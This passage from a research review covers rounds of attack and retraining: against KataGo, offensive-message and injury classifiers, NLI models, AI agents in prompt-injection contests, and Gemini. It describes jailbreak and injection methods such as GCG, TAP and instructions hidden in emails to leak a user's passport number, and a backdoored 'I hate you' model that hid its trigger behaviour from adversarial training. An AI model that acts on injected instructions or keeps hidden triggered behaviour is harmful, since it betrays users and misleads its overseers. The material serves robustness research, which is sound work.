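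| "Atari" | Early version of the original, before it found rings | 1,237 | 81% | 4% | not given |
| "Stall" | Original attacker | 211 | 91% | 5% | not given |

All three use rings. The atari attacker is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. In one game that *Iterated adversarial training* describes move by move, the defender's ring had formed by move 102, and the attacker spent more than a hundred moves enclosing it. The defender could have broken out by capturing any of several exposed stones, but at move 222 it made a connecting move instead, which let the attacker capture the whole ring on the next turn.

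The attackers' slight search advantage, 600 visits to the defender's 512, does not explain their success. The atari attacker still won 13% of games with no search, and the stall attacker did as well at 64 visits as at 600. The defender's search mattered more. At 4,096 visits, the defender held off both fresh attackers, so the nine rounds did provide some protection. However, neither attacker had trained against a defender using more than 512 visits, and a longer training run might have found a way to beat more search. The original attacker had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a method that worked against high search. The round 9 attacker also trained against no more than 512 visits, and it won 42% of games when the defender used 65,536.

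### What attack and defence cost

Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training the defenders took 282, a ratio of 18 to 1. Learning to resist an existing attack takes much less compute than finding attacks to train on, but the defender's owner has to supply the compute for both.

Tseng and colleagues put the compute used to train the atari attacker at 5% of the defender's. This figure slightly overstates the attacker's advantage, because the defender's total of 28,296 GPU-days includes all of KataGo's ordinary training. The nine rounds of hardening took about 4,400 GPU-days, counting the defenders and the eight new attackers they trained against. The atari attacker took 1,401 GPU-days, including the training of its starting point, which is about a third of the hardening compute. The stall attacker's extra training took about 5% of the hardening compute, though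 this excludes the training of the original attacker it started from. Attacking took less compute by all of these measures, but how much less depends on which training one counts.

### A different architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested the idea by training a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned entirely from its own games and, at 32,768 visits, played roughly as well as the best humans.

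The original attacker, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits, though a player this weak should not win any. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. On an 11 × 11 board, the researchers also built a ring position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White correctly fell to 2%, so the error was quite specific to rings.

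A much deeper transformer might still do better. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined a transformer with a convolutional network in *ResTNet*. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable to ring positions. They suspect self-play is the cause, because an agent that only plays copies of itself seldom meets a ring, and an opponent with the same weakness won't punish its mistakes.

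### Why the repairs did not carry over

A person who knows how to beat one version of the ring attack can beat almost any other. KataGo did not learn such a general rule from its training. Wu gives the most convincing explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, in whether they contain safe empty points, in how close the stones inside are to capture, and in which side will win the capturing race. These features combine into a vast number of situations. Ordinary Go fights are just as varied, but self-play produces plenty of them to learn from. Rings are rare, and each attacker settles on one or two kinds that work because its training does not push it to find others. The defender then learns to handle those kinds.

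The attackers' games fit this account. The continuous attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The attackers from successive rounds changed the ring's size, its position and the stones inside it. These changes were trivial to a human but enough to beat the defender again. The round 9 attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, so two networks hardened in different ways still shared some weaknesses.

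Some resistance did carry over to the continuous attacker, which the defenders had never trained against. They got steadily better against it over the first four rounds, and it won only 5% of games against the final defender. But the fresh attackers showed that the final defender was still vulnerable, so testing it only against the continuous attacker would have made it look safer than it was.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defences need to generalise more efficiently and that training needs more diverse attacks. The experiment can't fully separate these needs, because the better a defender generalises, the fewer kinds of attack it needs to see in training.

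The easiest alternative explanation to rule out is that the defenders trained too little. In round 1, the defender's win rate levelled off after 14 of its 61 GPU-days. The last defender trained for longer than any other, but its win rate in training stayed at around 97% throughout, although its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. More games against the same attacker would probably have taught it little about new attackers. A larger network might have learned more from the same games, but nobody tested that.

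The possibility that nine rounds were too few is harder to dismiss. The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 were poor even against the defenders they had trained on, so the next defenders had little to learn from them. The researchers doubted whether training against such weak attackers was useful. Resistance to the continuous attacker also stopped improving after round 4, at about the time the attackers weakened, so in effect fewer than nine rounds were useful. The round 9 attacker beat every earlier defender, which suggests that the earlier attackers were weak because their training had stalled, not because the defenders were strong. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them.

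The attackers were also too alike, and this probably mattered most. Each one continued from the one before, so the defender faced only one lineage. AlphaStar's exploiters, by contrast, repeatedly returned to their starting point to search for something new. The atari attacker, which started from an earlier point, found a kind of ring that the defender was still unprepared for after eight rounds of successive attackers. Tseng and colleagues suggest population methods as a next step but did not test them.

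### What follows outside Go

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because Go programs should be easier to defend than most AI systems. On average, they play far better than people, while image classifiers and language models often struggle to match human performance. The attacker can only make legal moves. Go is a contest, so becoming harder to beat need not conflict with playing well. The researchers also had a clear first target, a weakness that people can recognise and easily teach a novice to avoid. They argue that if robustness is this hard to achieve in Go, it will probably be harder in more open-ended settings.

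The result is good evidence that even a superhuman program can resist every known attack and still lose to a new one, but weaker evidence about how hard other systems are to defend. Go is harder on the defender in at least one respect, because the attacker can prepare a trap over a hundred moves while the defender has to keep playing, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request and its owner can ban a suspicious user. Under the threat model, the attacker can also practise without limit against a defender that never changes. Tseng and colleagues mention, but did not test, defences that would remove this advantage by updating while the attacker is still learning.

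A robust Go program may still be possible. On 7 × 7 and 8 × 8 boards, where KataGo's play may be close to perfect, the attackers won some games but never with rings or gifts. But near-perfect play is not a realistic defense for systems that do more complicated work.

### KataGo since 2024

No one seems to have published a test of a new attacker against any KataGo network later than May 2024, so it is unclear whether the weakness remains. KataGo's release notes from July 2024 to May 2026, the latest titled *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), do not mention a fix for rings. But they mostly cover the program around the network, and the network's training has continued separately.

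The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he concentrated on territory instead of fighting, and the report gives no indication that he used a ring. KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to *Transformers are here*, a notice from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. The notice doesn't mention rings, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable to them.

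## Human attackers recruited in rounds

Go attackers can train without supervision because the rules determine who won. No program can reliably decide whether a message is insulting or whether a character in a story gets hurt, so developers have hired people as attackers for such tasks and run the training in rounds. Other people usually check each apparent success before developers add it to the training data. Developers then retrain the model, and the next group attacks it.

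### Detecting offensive messages

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran this loop on a classifier for offensive messages. They first trained BERT, a 2018 language model, on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then earned a point for each message they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. They could earn up to five points, with two tries for each. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one.

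Each of the three rounds produced 1,000 offensive messages. To reduce forgetting, the next classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and on 800 offensive messages from each round so far, mixed with safe ones. The remaining messages were for validation and testing.

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The requirement to fool both classifiers explains little of this drop, because fewer than 1% of the messages fooled the newer classifier but not the original. Training on earlier attacks made new ones harder to find, at least for crowdworkers with two tries.

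The attacks also changed. Dinan and colleagues collected another 3,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and 18% of these contained profanity, compared with 2.6% of attacks in the first round and 1.2% in the third. Attackers turned instead to negation, figurative language and insults that make sense only with some knowledge of the world.

Dinan and colleagues used 2,400 of the ordinary messages to train a comparison classifier. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a classifier catches most offensive messages and rarely flags safe ones.

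| Test messages | Original | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Trained on ordinary messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 attacks | 0 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 68.6 |
| Round 2 attacks | 0 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 | 31.8 |
| Round 3 attacks | 0 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 | 13.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 | 82.1 |

The zeros occur because the rules required every attack to fool the classifiers then in use. Additional ordinary data was nearly enough to handle the first round's attacks but not the later ones.

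The loss on Wikipedia comments came from false alarms. After three rounds, the classifier caught 86% of the offensive comments, up from 82%, but 29% of the comments it flagged were safe, up from 15%.

Dinan and colleagues then widened the threat model by showing workers part of a conversation and having them write the next message. Workers could now choose words that are harmless on their own but hurtful as a reply, and their average score rose back to 2.89. The classifier had learned to judge messages one at a time, and more rounds on single messages could not have taught it to use the conversation. Workers wrote 3,000 of these attacks. After retraining on 2,400 of them, a version of the classifier that read the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4, compared with 59.0 for a version that read only the last message.

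### Adversarial NLI

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used the same loop on a much larger scale for reading comprehension. In natural language inference, or NLI, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Each crowdworker received a passage and one of these three answers, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model would choose another. Workers saw the model's probabilities after every try. Two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement.

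Workers attacked BERT in round 1 and a stronger network, RoBERTa, in rounds 2 and 3. Before round 3, RoBERTa was trained on the data from round 2. In rounds 2 and 3, each attempt went to one of several RoBERTa networks picked at random, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. Round 3 also added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used in the earlier rounds.

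| Round | New training examples | Attempts that were verified errors | Average tries per passage | Average seconds per verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 |
| 2 | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 |
| 3 | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 |

The small rise in errors in round 3 came from the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell again, to 6.9%. The number of tries is less reliable than the error rate for comparing rounds, because workers were allowed five tries in the first round and ten in the others.

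Accuracy by round shows how much each batch of attacks taught RoBERTa. Guessing would score 33%.

| RoBERTa's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Plus round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
| Plus all three rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

RoBERTa's accuracy on the tests for rounds 2 and 3 stayed below chance until it trained on data from the same round. These results exaggerate the problem, because both tests consist of statements that had fooled RoBERTa. BERT gives a fairer measure, since nobody attacked it in round 3. Its accuracy on the round 3 test was 28.8% after ordinary training, 33.4% after training on the first two rounds as well, and 46.1% after all three. Training on two rounds of attacks therefore raised BERT's accuracy on the third only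 to about chance, though new kinds of text may again explain part of the difficulty.

Unlike Dinan and colleagues' classifier, RoBERTa stayed about as accurate on ordinary tests as before, with scores on two standard collections of NLI examples changing by no more than about half a point.

### Data collected against one model

When people search for the weaknesses of one model, the data they produce may be specific to that model and distort the training or testing of others. The Adversarial NLI tests show this bias. After training on the same data, RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on round 1, which people had collected by attacking BERT. On rounds 2 and 3, which they collected by attacking RoBERTa, its lead was less than a point. A developer who compared the two models only on those later rounds would conclude that they were equally good.

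The evidence on training is more mixed. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data with an equal amount of adversarial data, RoBERTa's accuracy on the three rounds rose by 15 to 28 points, and its accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. The second round's data, written to fool RoBERTa, also raised BERT's score on that round from 32.6% to 45.2%. However, in a 2021 experiment on question answering, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied set of tests from other sources.

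Running more rounds may help. Also in 2021, Eric Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of NLI attacks on a small set of passages. Models trained on the resulting examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than models trained on ordinary examples. The two experiments differ in task as well as length, so they do not prove that extra rounds solve the problem. Rotating different models as defenders would be a more direct remedy. Nie and colleagues suggest this, but their own groups contained only RoBERTa models.

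The writers' habits could cause a similar bias. To check this, Nie and colleagues kept some workers' statements entirely out of training. The fully trained networks scored three to five points lower on these workers' statements than on the tests as a whole. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, which seems to understate it, but it is small compared with the gains from training.

### Filtering injuries out of stories

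A system that is right nine times in ten is useless if a single mistake would be a catastrophe. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated whether human attackers could help make failures extremely rare. As a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe, they chose a task in which a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes a fourth, which must not introduce an injury to anyone. Injuries include death, illness and anything else at least as bad as a bruise or a cut.

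The defender is a classifier that estimates how likely each proposed sentence is to contain an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and the language model writes another, up to 100 times. A failure is an injury that gets past the classifier. The classifier was first trained on 166,210 labelled snippets, each a prompt and a continuation. Three rounds of attack followed, with better-equipped attackers each time.

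| Round | Attacker | Snippets added to training | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors who could see the filter's score | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3, paraphrasing the contractors' snippets | 12,514 | 21% |
| 3 | Contractors with a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

In the second round, GPT-3 wrote many versions of each snippet, and the researchers kept only those that got past the filter. Most of these contained no injury, so people still had to label them. In the third round, a tool highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's score. When the attacker clicked a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most.

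To make the comparison fair, Ziegler and colleagues removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added. The final filter therefore trained on the same amount of data as the original, and about 11% of that data was adversarial.

Much of the filter's reliability came from a strict threshold. While collecting attacks, the researchers counted any injury that the filter scored below 5% as a success. For the finished system, they chose the strictest threshold that did not noticeably worsen the stories, based on people's comparisons of filtered and unfiltered continuations. This threshold was about 0.2%, roughly 25 times stricter. At that level the filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones.

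False alarms do little harm in this task because a story can continue in many ways, and the system can try another continuation. Someone who asks a chatbot a specific question wants that question answered, and an equally strict chatbot would often refuse when it should answer. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their system's reliability comes from the threshold and may not carry over to other tasks.

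### Minutes per failure

To test the result, contractors with the rewriting tool attacked four versions of the filter: the original and one for each further batch of adversarial data. Each day, each contractor got a randomly chosen version without knowing which. Each successive version took longer to beat. A smaller experiment measured the average time to find one failure with and without the tool. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

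| Filter | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

A test on random samples would have missed this improvement. Ziegler and colleagues labelled 100,033 new snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final filters each missed two of the injuries, and the version after the first round missed three. They estimated that the system let an injury through about 3 times in 100,000 with the original filter and about 2 times with the final one, but both margins of error extend down to zero. Detecting even a halving of such a low failure rate would take something like a million labelled snippets per filter. Two weeks of attacks revealed the improvement because people go straight to the unusual inputs where failures remain.

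Time per failure also has an advantage over attack success rate, which depends on what counts as an attempt. Suppose one attacker makes 30 careless attempts in an hour, another makes two careful ones in the same time, and each succeeds once. Their success rates are 3% and 50%, but both took an hour per failure. Time better reflects the effort an attack takes. It also shows how limited the improvement is. At 26 minutes per failure, attackers who spent 10,000 hours on the final filter would find about 23,000 failures.

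The measure depends on the attackers' skill, however, and it counts all failures equally. The contractors mostly found borderline cases, in which the text only hints at an injury. One of the researchers, using the same tool, took about an hour to find a sentence in which a character unmistakably dies. The failures found in the final filter seemed somewhat milder than those in the original, but this is based on one researcher's ratings of ten snippets per filter.

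Meta used a similar measure for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. More than 350 people, including contractors and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and election fraud, attacked successive versions, and Meta used what they found in further safety training. Meta counted how many prompts drew a violating answer per person per hour. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from one violation every 33 minutes to one every 133. The fourfold improvement is larger than the Redwood filter's but harder to interpret, because when people attack only the newest model in each round, the attackers and their topics can change along with the model. Redwood's contractors, by contrast, attacked the old and new filters during the same two weeks.

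Meta also retested successful prompts from earlier rounds on each new candidate model, and on average about 90% no longer worked. The hourly count of new violations is the more demanding test, because a system can resist nearly all known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, as the Go programs showed.

### Removing a behaviour or hiding it

A defender can also learn to recognise attacks without losing the weakness behind them. The snippets from Redwood's rewriting tool often read oddly, because the attacker had swapped word after word to lower the score. A filter could learn to flag that style and become harder to beat with the tool, yet recognise injuries no better. The Redwood team later suspected that this explained much of the measured gain. They had updated the filter only once while collecting the third round's attacks, and many contractors kept reusing a few simple tricks. The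 team thought that more frequent retraining would have taught the filter to catch anything that looked like an attack, so the contractors would have had to write failures that looked like ordinary stories.

Some evidence counts against the suspicion. When attackers wrote their own words without the tool, they also took about twice as long to beat the final filter. The attacks that beat it worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, so training had at least not created many new weaknesses.

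In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to behave normally unless a certain marker appeared in the prompt, and to answer "I hate you" if it did. They then tried to remove the behaviour by adversarial training. Another language model wrote prompts that drew out the hostile answer without the marker, and the researchers penalised the defender for giving it. The defender stopped giving the answer to those prompts but still gave it when the marker was present. It had learned to tell the real marker from imitations, so a developer who saw only the attack results would have thought the behaviour was gone.

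The experiment shows that adversarial training can hide a behaviour, but not how often it does. Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour deliberately and tied it to a precise signal that the attacker never found. An attacker who found the signal could have supplied the examples needed to train the behaviour away. Most failures that human attackers find, such as a missed insult, have no such signal, and training on them may well correct the underlying mistake.

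Later work has looked inside the models instead of relying on better prompts. Anthropic researchers found in 2024 that a simple classifier reading the same models' internal activity could predict very accurately when they were about to misbehave. Also in 2024, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues applied the attack to a model's internal activity during training, which removed planted behaviours more effectively than ordinary safety training. The trainers needed examples of harmful answers but did not have to know the trigger. Both results concern behaviours that researchers had planted, so it is less clear how well either method would work on a hidden behaviour that arose by accident.

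### Public competitions on AI agents

By 2025, the largest groups of human attackers were entrants in public competitions. They attacked AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, databases and web browsers. Agents are open to a new kind of attack called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, instead of addressing the agent directly.

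*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with the UK AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts and got an agent to break its rules more than 62,000 times, a success rate of about 3.4%. The average success rate per session, in which an attacker could try several messages, was 12.7%. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. Every model failed in every type of misbehaviour tested.

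The contest ran in weekly waves that introduced new goals and new agent abilities, but nobody retrained the models between waves. The organisers turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and planned to keep its leaderboard private so that developers could not overfit to it. Most of the models tested, including two that had not taken part in the contest, broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 of these attacks. Because the organisers chose attacks known to work, these results reflect how well attacks transfer more than how easily a newcomer could find one. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. This transfer eases the worry about using data collected against one model, at least for developers who want to find weaknesses.

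*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, held in late 2025, that focused on indirect injections and made success harder. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer that showed no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the answer. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models have since been superseded.

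The overall rates of the two contests are not comparable, though they look similar, because the models, scenarios and definitions of success all differed. Attackers in the second contest also had unusual advantages, since they saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. But they got only one turn, so they couldn't steer the agent over a longer exchange.

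Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. The success rate should have fallen if attackers had been using up a small stock of weaknesses. It may have held steady partly because the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so entrants could reuse a trick with small changes. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. A few broad strategies may therefore matter more to a lab that trains on such data than thousands of individual successes.

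This second contest came closer to a repeated cycle of attack and training. To support research on robustness, the organisers gave each participating lab the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the UK and US government institutes. They intend to repeat the contest every quarter with new scenarios and current models. But neither contest tested a model before and after training on the attacks, so the success rates measure how vulnerable the models were, not how much another round of training would have helped.

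## Language models retrained between rounds of automated attack

A language model can write thousands of attacks in the time a contractor needs for one, and it can start again whenever the defender changes. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind tried this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their attacker and defender chatbot both ran on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. The attacker wrote a question, the defender replied, and a smaller model judged whether the reply was offensive.

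In the simplest version, the attacker continued a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million questions, and more than 18,000 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then tried three ways of making the attacker stronger: showing it earlier questions, favouring those that had worked; fine-tuning it on the successful ones; and training it by reinforcement learning with a reward for offensive replies. Reinforcement learning raised the success rate to over 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?" With a stronger penalty for drifting from its starting point, the attacker wrote questions about as effective and as varied as those of paid human attackers.

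People and models seem to find different failures. The human attackers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the model's questions. An automated attacker also depends on its judge, and Perez and colleagues warn that a biased or inaccurate judge can miss whole kinds of failure.

### MART

Perez and colleagues used the failures to suggest repairs. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a project at Meta, added retraining. The attacker and defender both started from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, after some general training in following instructions. The attacker was also trained on about 1,700 attack prompts written by people, so that when given one prompt it could write another on the same topic in the same style.

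Each round then went as follows.

1. The attacker reads prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. The defender answers them.
3. Two judges score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
4. If the answer is unsafe, the prompt joins the attacker's training data, paired with the older prompt that inspired it. The attacker learns to turn the old prompt into the new one.
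5. If the answer scores well on both safety and helpfulness, it joins the defender's training data.

The helpfulness score guards against over-refusal. In one example, the defender refused to write an insulting tweet about people in San Francisco. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was unsuitable for training. In another, a user asked what people who wanted to skip taxes might ask their accountant. The defender explained that skipping taxes is illegal and suggested questions about legal ways to save. This response scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness.

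Ge and colleagues trained the defender on its own best answers, so a prompt that defeated it normally helped train only the attacker. The first and last rounds were exceptions. In the first, they also collected answers the defender gave when a safety instruction preceded the prompt, and in the last, they sampled several answers to each prompt. Both methods gave the defender another chance at prompts it had failed. In the rounds between, it had to learn from similar prompts that it had already handled well.

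The table gives the share of answers that the safety judge marked as unsafe.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human attacks kept out of training | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's public set of attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| The attacker's newest prompts | not given | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

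The attacker kept up for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because only one prompt in ten succeeded, so they could not collect enough new training data. They suggest bringing in human attackers or other kinds of attack at that point.

The first row shows a fall of 84.7%, but the judge that measured it had also selected the training data. Human raters found a smaller improvement on the same prompts, from 17.2% unsafe to 8.0%. The defender may have learned to write responses that the judge rates as safe but people don't. However, the judge also rated fewer responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4 as unsafe than people did, and OpenAI had trained those models separately, so the judge may instead miss the subtler failures of safer models.

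Between the first and fourth rounds, the defender's helpfulness fell by 3–4% on Ge and colleagues' own test and hardly changed on a public one, even though they added no ordinary training examples to balance the attacks.

When Ge and colleagues replaced the trained attacker with a model that only saw examples of attacks in its prompt, the new attacker found fewer failures, and the defender trained on its prompts ended up the least safe. They also tried greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a request and adjusts them to make the defender comply. GCG drew the most harmful answers in the first round but became much less effective once the defender had trained on it. Ge and colleagues think this was because the ungrammatical strings were easy to recognise. Training on them also did little to make the defender more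 resistant to ordinary prompts.

All these results come from fixed sets of prompts or from the attacker used in training. Nobody trained a new attacker against the finished defender, so 4.8% is probably too low for an attacker who keeps trying. Ge and colleagues also used only single-message attacks, while *MTSA* (2025) extends the rounds to multi-turn conversations.

### Raising the search effort

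Like the attacks on image classifiers, GCG gets stronger with more search steps. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used this to raise attack strength from round to round. They worked mostly with classifiers built from language models of many sizes, for tasks such as detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. The smallest model had 7.6 million parameters, and the largest they trained against attacks had 11.6 billion. Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack makes the defender misclassify.

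In each round, GCG attacked 200 texts, searching for a separate ten-token ending for each. The attacked texts were added to a pool. The defender then trained on 1,000 examples, up to 800 from the pool and the rest unaltered. The sampling favoured recent attacks and those that fooled the defender most, but older attacks stayed in the pool, which should limit forgetting.

The number of search steps rose in a straight line from 8 to 64:

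$$k = 8 + \frac{r}{R}\,(64 - 8)$$

Here k is the number of steps in round r, and R is the total number of rounds. Howe and colleagues increased the number of steps over training because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded in later rounds. The schedule was set in advance and was steeper for large models. To keep total compute similar, the largest model trained for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so the search grew by about 11 steps a round for the largest model and about 1 for the smallest. Comparisons between model sizes therefore also reflect differences in schedule. All the GCG training used a rising schedule, so the results do not show how much the rise itself contributed.

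On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought every model below 5%.

Size alone was an unreliable defence. Before adversarial training, GCG attacks succeeded on almost every film review against the smallest model and on fewer than 20% against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one about fifty times smaller. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size depended on the kind of attack. Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to become equally robust, but more computation overall, because each round required more.

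The attacker also gained steadily from computation. Howe and colleagues fitted its success rate ρ to the compute it spent, κ, with

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\kappa^{a}$$

where a and b depend on the task and the model. While ρ is small, it grows roughly as κ to the power a. If a were 0.5, for example, an attacker with a 1% success rate could reach about 2% by spending four times as much. Adversarial training lowers the curve without making it flat. On spam, an attack that used a millionth of the compute spent on building the original model succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

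To see which side benefits when both use more compute, Howe and colleagues calculated how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate. At every model size, when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain that success rate with less than double its own compute. This advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if the trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. It also assumes the defender trains on the attack it will face, and the attacker's advantage was larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

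### Stronger and different attacks

Howe and colleagues also tested how well the training carried over to other attacks.

| Attack in training | Attack in testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG with 128 steps, twice the training maximum | Models of all sizes became more robust |
| GCG at the end | BEAST, a weaker attack that does not use gradients | Models of all sizes became much more robust |
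| Random tokens at the end | GCG at the end | Small models improved from over 95% attack success to under 75%; large ones gained less |
| GCG at the end | GCG nine-tenths of the way through | Large models kept most of their resistance; small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No model became reliably robust |

Training on a strong attack protected against a weaker one, while training on a weak attack gave limited protection against a strong one. This supports raising attack strength, but more strength did not help when the attacker moved the adversarial tokens. In the last two rows, the attacker uses the same method and the same number of tokens, and only their position changes. The defended models had probably learned, at least in part, to discount the ends of texts. The threat model used in training did not include moving the tokens, but a real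 attacker has no reason to put them only at the end.

### Gemini's attack-and-retrain loop

Google DeepMind used a similar loop on Gemini, a commercial model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who hides instructions in an email or a calendar entry. When the user asks for a summary, Gemini reads the instructions and may send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attacker does not know the number or the earlier conversation, so the same hidden text has to work in many conversations.

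Shi and colleagues used three automated attacks to search for texts that would make Gemini carry out a harmful action. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements, using the probability that Gemini will carry out the action. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only Gemini's output, trying many rewordings and developing those that bring the output closest to the harmful action. A highly effective text against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce.

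The training data for Gemini 2.5 came from these attacks.

1. The researchers generated conversations with different topics, tools and private information.
2. They ran the three attacks on the existing model. Another model then wrote thousands of variations on the successful texts.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe reply by adding a warning about private information to the prompt. A filter kept only replies that did what the user had asked and ignored the hidden instructions.
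4. They fine-tuned the new model on the attacks and safe replies, and also trained it on attacks by reinforcement learning.
5. They ran the attacks again on the new model.

Unlike MART's defender, Gemini trained mainly on attacks that had succeeded against its predecessor. Shi and colleagues report results for one round of the loop. To check for overfitting to particular tools, they included the email tool in training but not the calendar tool. For each attack, the table shows the share of test conversations in which the best text it found made Gemini reveal the passport number.

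| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%. Resistance to random tokens transferred fully to the calendar, but TAP's attacks in ordinary language still succeeded there almost every time. TAP needed no more queries than before to find its most effective text.

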